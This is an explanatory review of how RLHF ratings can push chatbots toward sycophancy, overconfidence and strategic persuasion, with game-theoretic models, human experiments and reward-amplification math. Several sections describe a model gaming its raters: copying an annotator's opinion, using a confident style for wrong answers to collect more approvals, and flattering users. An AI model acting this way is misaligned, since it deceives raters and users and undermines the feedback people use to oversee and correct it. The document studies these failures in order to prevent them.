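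The formal model is also unrealistic because people do not calculate expected values. Lang and Forré doubt that anyone forms a probability for each possible sequence of events, and expect people to think instead about a few broad features, such as whether the installation worked. A real rater can probably still be misled despite these differences, since Lang and colleagues regard their assumption about how people choose as optimistic and expect real difficulties to be at least as bad. Their model also assumes that what the rater sees depends on what happened, as a log does, whereas a chatbot writes its own account of the work and can state that the installation succeeded whether or not it did.

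### Checking a reply against one's own view

Raters often have their own opinion to compare a reply with. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can cause problems in a firm where managers judge work subjectively. The firm has to reward good work to get any effort from its employees, but the same reward gives them a reason to conform to the manager's opinion, even if the manager doesn't enjoy being agreed with.

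Robin Hanson describes the mechanism in his essay *Why Yes Men*. A manager wants to know a number X, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can study the problem and produce an estimate S, which gets more accurate with effort. The manager has a rougher estimate, B, and can't see how hard the worker tried. If nobody will ever learn the true value of X, the manager can only compare S with B, and pays the worker more the closer the two estimates are.

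A worker who knows nothing about B does best by estimating X well, since B is probably close to X. But a worker who can find out what the manager thinks earns more by shading the report towards that view, so studying the manager becomes as profitable as studying the problem.

When the worker is a chatbot, copying the annotator's judgment can make its answers less accurate. Suppose an annotator checks answers to yes-or-no questions, and the annotator's own check is right 80 percent of the time. The chatbot's evidence is right 90 percent of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. The annotator compares a reply that answers yes with one that answers no and, having nothing else to go on, picks the one that matches the check. A reply based on the chatbot's evidence matches in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of cases. If the chatbot can predict the result of the check and copies it,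 its reply matches every time. The annotator then picks the chatbot's reply 100 percent of the time instead of 74, but the chatbot's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 80.

The annotator is right to treat agreement with the check as a sign of quality until training rewards it. While the chatbot relies on its own evidence, answers that match the check are right 97 percent of the time, and answers that don't match are right 69 percent of the time. Once the chatbot copies the check, matching answers are right only 80 percent of the time, but an annotator who still treats them as independent confirmation will be 97 percent sure of them.

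That false certainty is an effect on the annotator's beliefs, but the chatbot didn't need it to win the comparison. It won by matching a view the annotator already had, much as praise can exploit an existing taste.

Hanson thinks the model doesn't explain why managers of real yes-men usually make their opinions plain, when a manager who wants honest effort should hide their own estimate until the report is in. Chatbot users, however, have an ordinary reason to reveal their opinions. They explain what they think so that the system can help them, and then they rate the answer. Paid annotators' opinions are harder to infer when they judge replies to other people's messages, because those messages don't contain the annotators' views, but the system can still learn which opinions annotators tend to share. The model fits badly when raters have no opinion of their own, as with a question far outside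 their knowledge, because they are then back to judging from incomplete information.

Economists have disputed how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that optimally designed contracts can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. The conflict that Prendergast described therefore depends on the form of the contract. Ordinary RLHF uses a simple form, in which a reply gets a higher reward if the rater prefers it. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, find that competing for rank can push employees into excessive agreement with preconceived notions. Replies compete in much the same way in a pairwise comparison, so comparing them is not by itself a safeguard.

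### Sixty thumbs-up for thirty right answers

The rater in the third model knows more than any real rater does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why.

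With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

The same numbers apply to a chatbot. Suppose it answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 right. The rater knows this record but can't check individual answers, and gives a thumbs-up if an answer has at least a 50 percent chance of being right. The chatbot can answer in a confident or a hedged style, and the rater knows exactly how often it uses each style for right and wrong answers.

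| Answers in a confident style | Chance that a confident answer is right | Chance that a hedged answer is right | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | (none hedged) | 0 |
| The 30 right ones | 100% | 0% | 30 |
| The 30 right ones and 30 wrong ones | 50% | 0% | 60 |
| The 30 right ones and 40 wrong ones | 43% | 0% | 0 |

In the third row, 30 of the 70 wrong answers, or three sevenths, are in the confident style. A confident answer has an even chance of being right, so the rater approves all 60. This result doesn't depend on an exact tie. With 29 wrong answers in the confident style, the chance is 51 percent and the chatbot gets 59 thumbs-up.

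The rater has made no error in reasoning but has gained nothing from the chatbot's choice of style. The 100 verdicts in the third row include 30 thumbs-up for right answers and 40 thumbs-down for wrong ones, so 70 are correct. A rater who gave every answer a thumbs-down would also be correct 70 times. If the chatbot used the confident style only when it was right, all 100 verdicts would be correct, but the chatbot would get half as many thumbs-up.

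A stricter rater limits the gain. The largest share of answers that can get a thumbs-up is the share that are right divided by the rater's threshold, capped at 100 percent. A threshold of 75 percent allows 40 thumbs-up in this example. A better chatbot has the same incentive when the rater is stricter. With 80 right answers and a threshold of 90 percent, it can get 88 thumbs-up by sounding confident in all 80 right answers and 8 wrong ones. With 80 right answers and a threshold of 50 percent, it gets 100 thumbs-up by using one style for every answer, so the rater learns nothing from the style.

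### Average belief and the approval threshold

This result is consistent with the exception in Lang and colleagues' paper, where a rater who knows the policy makes no error on average, because the rater's average belief is correct here too. In the third row of the table, the rater gives 60 answers a 50 percent chance of being right and 40 answers no chance, which averages 30 percent, the true share of right answers. The average is also 30 percent in every other row. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only constraint rational updating puts on a persuader, who can spread the receiver's beliefs out in any way that leaves their average unchanged.

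If the rater scored each answer by its chance of being right, the total would therefore be the same for every mix of styles. Lang and colleagues' result holds because their raters judge by expected value, and RLHF can recover that value from how often raters prefer one job to another. A thumbs-up discards this detail. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right gets the same thumbs-up as a certain one, and an answer with a 30 percent chance gets none, just like a hopeless one. The chatbot gains by lowering the rater's confidence in answers that would fail anyway and raising it in others just enough for them to pass.

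The gain shrinks if raters' thresholds differ enough. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Half of the raters then approve an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, and 30 percent approve one with a 30 percent chance. Average approval equals average belief again, so no mix of styles gets more approval than another. The 60 thumbs-up depend on many raters having similar thresholds. That seems plausible for a crude choice between a thumb up and a thumb down, but it is an assumption about people that doesn't follow from the theory.

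*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also applies this theory to AI and includes a receiver who acts once their belief passes a threshold. The economist Karthik Tadepalli is more doubtful, and expects in *Bayesian persuasion* that for most real questions it will be practically impossible to define the set of possible states of the world. The thumbs-up example avoids this difficulty by treating each answer as either right or wrong, but a real answer may be correct but badly sourced, or good advice for someone in a different situation.

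The example also assumes that the chatbot can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, at least some of the time, and that something holds it to the chosen mix of styles. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the persuader cannot distort or conceal the result once it is known. The law requires this of the prosecutor, but nothing requires a chatbot to hedge its other 40 wrong answers.

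A per-turn objective makes this worse. Each additional wrong answer in a confident style can get a thumbs-up, while the damage to raters' trust in that style lowers the ratings of other replies, and the objective doesn't count that loss against this answer. Training therefore favors going beyond three sevenths. If raters notice at once, their trust in confident answers falls below the threshold and those answers stop getting a thumbs-up. If they don't notice, all 100 answers can get a thumbs-up, and the chatbot is now deceiving them in Lang and colleagues' sense. So 60 is the most a chatbot can get from fully informed raters with this threshold, but it can get more from raters who trust a confident style more than its record warrants. Finding out whether real raters do this requires experiments.

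## Do people rate flattering, agreeable or confident replies higher?

In most experiments, people rate chatbots that agree with them above chatbots that challenge them. Obvious flattery works less well and can lower trust. Confident wording makes people more likely to believe an answer, whether or not the answer is correct, but there is less evidence that it makes them more satisfied.

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people work on a task with a computer that praised their contributions. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance still rated the computer more highly than people who got neutral feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied sycophancy in chatbots and in the human comparisons that developers use to train them, and found that people can favour a reply that agrees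 with the user even when it is no more truthful. A reward model trained on such comparisons may develop a reward tilt, which means that it gives a higher average score for endorsing a user's false belief than for correcting it.

### Advice about a quarrel

The main evidence that one interaction can both change someone's judgment and earn a better rating comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 leading models side with their users. Among replies that took a clear position on the user's past or planned actions, the models approved 49 percent more often than humans did. On everyday advice questions, humans approved 39 percent of the time. The paper's chart labels the gap as a difference from that baseline, which would put the models at about 87 percent. The models also sided with the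 user in 51 percent of posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful acts such as lying and forging a signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, after registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Readers of the forum had judged that behaviour wrong, but the participants didn't know this. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

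The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What people saw | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| One reply, labelled as written by a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
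| Eight-turn chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Approval also raised people's trust in the chatbot by 6 to 9 percent and their stated likelihood of returning to it by 13 percent. People who received approval were less willing to repair the conflict than those who received disapproval, both in their ratings and in what they wrote to the other person in the dispute. When writing to that person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

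Neither a warm, human-like style nor a label saying who wrote the reply changed how much it affected people's judgments. However, people rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a human had written it. A rater can therefore think less of an adviser and still be swayed just as much. Many participants described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

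These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether approval raised ratings or disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. If a training method compares only an approving reply with a disapproving one, the approving reply is rated higher either way, but the distinction matters when a neutral reply is also available.

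The experiments also don't show whether people gave the higher ratings because their judgment had changed or because they already liked approval. In the real conflicts, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to.

### Approval compared with neutrality

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, whose replies went through a second step that removed any remaining praise or validation. In one experiment, 391 people each discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation and recognition of the user's strengths. The two scored about the same for practical advice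 and new perspectives.

Another 500 people had three-turn chats with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

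Here agreement kept its advantage when participants compared the three chatbots directly, so a good mood that made all three equally more appealing can't explain it. The participants' reasons suggest that they were rewarding the feeling of being understood, which fits an existing taste better than a changed belief about the quality of the advice. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and they may want to continue a conversation without judging its replies to be better.

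The evidence that approval changes people's judgment is weaker when sycophantic chatbots are compared with neutral ones. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. In their three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who used a chatbot had up to twelve conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral chatbot, but they were more certain than users of the challenging one.

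Disapproval may therefore have caused part of the change in the quarrel experiments by making people doubt themselves. The measures differ, though, because a person can feel more in the right without blaming the other side more. This result is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect, not a failed replication.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people rate a model higher the more it agrees with them. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, left another with its default behaviour, and told the other two to be either mildly or strongly sycophantic. Two hundred people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Each conversation could run to seven turns.

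The accuracy figures below come from a separate automated test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The satisfaction figures are differences from the accuracy-first version on a five-point scale.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction | Discussions where opinion changed | Discussions where confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | (baseline) | 36.1% | 13.9% |
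| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The accuracy-first version scored lowest for satisfaction and respectfulness, and people trusted it less than the default. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these measures, even though the strongly sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

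A likely reason is that the default was already agreeable. On tests where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the default matched it in 72 to 80 percent of cases, so it may have been getting most of the approval that agreement can bring. The experiment could also have missed a small gain, since each version had only about fifty users and the default's average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

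The share of discussions in which people changed their opinion did not differ detectably between the four versions. This suggests that an agreeable assistant can get better ratings without changing more minds, as we would expect if people simply like agreement. The versions could still have differed in their influence, because the count includes changes in any direction. People were also more likely to lose confidence in their opinion after talking to the accuracy-first version than after talking to the default. On contested policy questions, losing confidence may be a sign that the conversation was useful.

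Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people rated the accuracy-first version lower because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed, since their instructions changed both tone and content. An equally accurate but more polite assistant might close the gap if tone was responsible, but politeness would help less if people objected to the disagreement itself.

In a second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had drafted. Another AI model rated the finished emails about equally good whichever version people had used. Users of the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. The tasks were easy, and honest criticism might help more on harder ones.

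### When people notice the flattery

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) varied the amount of agreement in finer steps. They collected 1,003 valid questionnaires in which people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by a single AI reply that was critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply offered polite, limited support, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified the user's point of view.

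Participants trusted neutral or affirmative replies more than critical ones and rated them as more competent, but both ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was especially clear for conflicts at work. Participants' sense that a reply was sycophantic also increased most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels. Warmth ratings usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts they rose again for the most extreme praise. Yu and Rau didn't ask for an overall quality rating, so someone who wanted comfort might still have given a thumbs-up to a reply they trusted less.

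*Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 experiment with 224 people, suggests why open flattery can fail. When a model complimented users, adapting its opinions to theirs made it seem less authentic and reduced their trust. When the model kept a neutral tone, the same agreement seemed authentic and increased trust.

These findings suggest that people rate moderate agreement higher than open flattery, especially if they don't notice that the replies are aimed at pleasing them. In the quarrel experiments' live chats, the approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, and people who dealt with approving chatbots often called them objective. Yu and Rau's most sycophantic replies were much more blatant. This difference would explain why approval raised trust in the quarrel experiments and lowered it in Yu and Rau's.

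If ratings do peak at a moderate level of flattery, raters penalise flattery beyond that level, but only when they can detect it. Training on such ratings would still favour agreement up to that level, especially agreement that passes for independent judgment. Obvious flattery sometimes survives training too, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. None of these experiments used the ratings to train a model, so the effect on training is inferred from what people preferred.

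### Confident and longer answers

A reply can also influence its rater by sounding confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people single answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not the probability the model assigned to the answer.

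With the models' usual explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would assign the higher probability to the right answer about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' own probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about how reliable the answers were.

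The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the researchers spread these versions evenly over the same questions. People believed the answers more with each step up in expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

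Most participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. A rater who knows this little and gives a thumbs-up to any answer that seems likely enough to be right would approve more wrong answers if those answers were longer and more assertive.

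In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often people rely on confident and hedged answers. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 bilingual people and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65 percent of the time, ranging from 55 percent in French to 79 percent in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English.

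Since participants never saw the answers, their choices depended on the wording and on what they expected of an AI system. Their trust in strong wording was often misplaced with these models. When they used strong wording on a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o was wrong 15 percent of the time and the smallest Llama model 49 percent. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't make readers better at recognizing the remaining ones.

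Rathi and colleagues also point to evidence that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on emphatic ones. People may therefore believe a model more readily when its reply leaves out uncertainty than when it stresses certainty. Flattery also did better when it was less conspicuous.

### Wrong answers in conversation

A conversation gives people a chance to question a doubtful answer, but it also lets the system defend that answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. Each student had five conversations of up to five minutes. In the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against the student's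 answer to a question they had been unsure about.

One group of 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95 percent of those for whom it had always been right and 61 percent of those for whom it had always been wrong. Among another 128 students who got no feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 percent, so the assistant's record made almost no difference.

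The students' ratings followed a similar pattern. With feedback, they rated the always-right assistant 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 2.5. Without feedback, the scores were 4.5 and 3.9, a gap that could have been due to chance. The students without feedback noticed that the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes than the always-right one, but they thought it made no more than the assistant that was right half the time. People who rate a chatbot's reply as soon as they have read it usually have no feedback either.

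A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with it and got no feedback, it persuaded 38 percent if it had been right before and 48 percent if it had been wrong, again a difference that could be chance. Across all conditions, conversations persuaded 42 percent of students, while one-line hints that simply stated an answer persuaded 17 percent.

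Students resisted false arguments more often than true ones when they felt sure of their answers. In the first conversations of the two earlier experiments, which dealt with such questions, the assistant won 84 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57 percent when it argued for a falsehood. This gap disappeared on questions where students were unsure, which are the questions people are most likely to want help with. Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the student was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, but this correlation across conversations doesn't prove that flattery caused it.

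### Belief and satisfaction

People can believe an answer without being satisfied with it, and the evidence that confident wording increases satisfaction is mixed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people playing a word game were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice that included hedges or expressions of extra certainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty earned more trust and satisfaction than overconfident ones. Raters may therefore mark down exaggerated confidence as they do gushing praise. If so, stating a wrong answer plainly and without qualification would be least likely to lower its rating.

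Hedges can improve people's decisions while making the system look less capable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that people accepted 20.7 percentage points fewer wrong moves in a game when the AI hedged its descriptions, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Hedging also lowered the AI's perceived confidence by 27 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a smaller effect. People were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high rather than low.

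An experiment by Kim and colleagues, also described in *Why Bother Me Again?*, shows the trade-off most directly. When a model added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to its answers to search questions, people gave more accurate answers of their own but were less confident in the model's answers and less willing to act on them. If raters score a reply by how confident they feel in it, they will rate the hedged version lower even though it helped them more.

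## How does training turn a small tilt in ratings into a habit?

Training on ratings makes high-scoring replies more frequent, so a slightly higher average rating for one kind of reply can make a model produce it much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which this happens for replies that endorse a user's false belief. The paper's training objective scores one reply at a time, so the effect can occur without any reward for later turns.

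### Reweighting the base policy

Suppose a user's message x states or implies a false belief. The base policy π_base(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y before it is optimized against ratings, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that reply. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the old one. The number β sets the optimization pressure, because a larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the base policy. The best policy has an exact form:

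π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

This solution multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution.

Suppose the base policy endorses the false belief 20% of the time, and every endorsing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e¹, or about 2.72. The odds go from 20:80 to about 54:80, so the rate rises to about 40%. Doubling the optimization pressure to β = 4, with the same ratings, multiplies the original odds by e², or about 7.39, and raises the rate to about 65%.

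Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let g be any feature of a reply that can be measured. Their Theorem 1 gives the change in its average:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's replies, is positive when replies with more of the feature also tend to have larger exponential weights. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the change becomes

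p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of endorsing and non-endorsing replies under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(β·r) in each group. If the base policy almost never endorses the belief, the product p₁ · p₀ is close to zero, so training barely changes how often the model endorses it. The table keeps the reward gap at 0.5 and varies the starting rate.

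| Endorsement rate before training | After training at β = 2 | After training at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |

A model that is sure of the facts whatever the user believes therefore has some protection, but only against a large absolute change. The rate in the first row still grows sevenfold at β = 4 and would pass 50% at β = 14.

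Under weak optimization, the change depends only on averages. It is approximately β · Cov(g, r), which for endorsement equals β · p₁ · p₀ times the reward tilt, the average reward of endorsing replies minus that of correcting ones. A little optimization makes the model more sycophantic if the tilt is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N replies from the base policy and showing the user the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, and the corresponding change is

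N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here. If every endorsing reply outranks every correcting one, however narrowly, the user sees an endorsement whenever at least one of the N replies contains one. With a base rate of 20%, that happens 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% of the time for N = 16. Real scores overlap, so the rise would normally be slower.

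### From comparisons to a tilt

Optimization amplifies a tilt that is already in the reward. If the reward model learns from human comparisons, the tilt comes from pairs in which one reply endorses the belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two endorsements can show which is better written, but not how endorsements should score relative to corrections.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds of a rater choosing one over the other. The gap of 0.5 in the example above therefore corresponds to only a modest preference, with raters choosing the endorsement 62% of the time.

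Shapira and colleagues show that if people's choices fit the preference model, the reward tilt equals the average log-odds over such mixed pairs. A majority preference for endorsement doesn't guarantee that this average is positive, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, suppose nine in ten endorsing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsements win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimization would make the language model slightly less sycophantic.

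Stronger optimization reverses this result. It nearly eliminates the fawning replies, while the ordinary endorsements still outscore corrections. Endorsement rises from a starting rate of 20% to about 25% at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which endorsements score higher on average but a few corrections score so well that strong optimization favours correction, so a developer who knows only the average tilt can't be sure what heavy training will do.

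### Measured tilts

Shapira and colleagues measured how common a positive tilt is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous one. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Public reward models then scored the replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

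The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. The share of prompts with a positive tilt was similar across three reward models of different designs, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. But the replies were written on instruction, so they may differ in more than agreement. The supportive ones may sound more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt is also a question of taste, so agreeing with the user isn't a factual error. In it, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

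A second test used ordinary replies from a different model. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt they had measured and applied best-of-N. As N grew, endorsement became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This suggests that the tilt did not come only from the instructions. The test used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select replies, so it doesn't show that human raters would have made the same choices.

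### Reward models that exaggerate preferences

The theory assumes a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly. Real reward models can strengthen a weak preference before optimization begins, or learn one that people don't have.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to make them longer, more list-like, more sycophantic, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each pair of replies, they compared the choices of four reward models and three AI evaluators (language models that developers use as judges) with the majority view of three people. The AI systems chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one reply contained jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the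 time. In the test, the reward models preferred jargon much more strongly than people did.

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. The AI evaluators chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with an AI evaluator may introduce a tilt toward sycophancy that people don't have. The rewrites could be effusive, with phrases such as "your insightful question", so the human result fits the evidence that people don't reward obvious flattery.

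Less overt agreement does raise reward models' scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24 to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The 63% came from an older model, but one of the four newer ones reached 58%.

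Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a related result, in which an otherwise identical reply scored higher when it stated higher confidence. A model can therefore learn to sound certain even if raters don't like confident wording for its own sake.

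Correcting one of these biases can create another. Developers trained several of the newer models on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a model optimized to exploit either sycophancy or length increased both.

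### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing endorsement is

λ* = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.5β), so λ* is 0.5 at every β. The penalty exactly cancels the advantage of endorsement and leaves the rate at 20%, so it doesn't remove the sycophancy that the model had before training. The penalty is attractive because the resulting policy is closer, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF policy than any other that meets the constraint. For example, a clear correction that scored above a clumsy one before the penalty still does.

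The proof doesn't show how well the method works in practice, and Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that penalizing sycophancy made a reward model built from explicit criteria less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Before the penalty was added, sycophancy had raised the reward, even though the preferences came from an AI model following principles that discourage it.

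To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and must know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that people often imply their position and that a reply can support it through selective framing, so any detector will make mistakes that training may exploit. Suppose the detector misses a quarter of the endorsing replies in the worked example because they are too subtle. At β = 4 with the penalty of 0.5, open endorsements gain no advantage, but subtle ones are still favored by a factor of 7.39. Total endorsement rises from 20% to 39%, and about seven in ten endorsements are subtle.

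Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement from reward models' calculations by finding a direction in a model's activations associated with agreement and subtracting it. Similar corrections reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, but this one couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. A simple detector of agreement may therefore penalize a model for confirming what the user got right.

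### When users rate replies to their own prompts

Raters may favour a reply that endorses a user's false belief because it seems kinder, or because they share the belief. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when users rate replies to their own prompts. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception usually believes it, whereas an independent annotator may not.

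Suppose, as an invented example, that people who share the misconception choose the endorsement 80% of the time, and people who don't share it choose it 40% of the time. If users who share it rate their own prompts, the tilt is the log-odds of 80%, or about 1.39. If independent annotators rate them instead and one in five shares the misconception, the endorsement wins 48% of comparisons and the tilt is about −0.08. Training at β = 2 would then raise the endorsement rate from 20% to 80% with the users' ratings, but lower it to 18% with the annotators'. If nine in ten annotators share the misconception, however, the endorsement wins 76% of comparisons, so separating the rater from the user helps much less.

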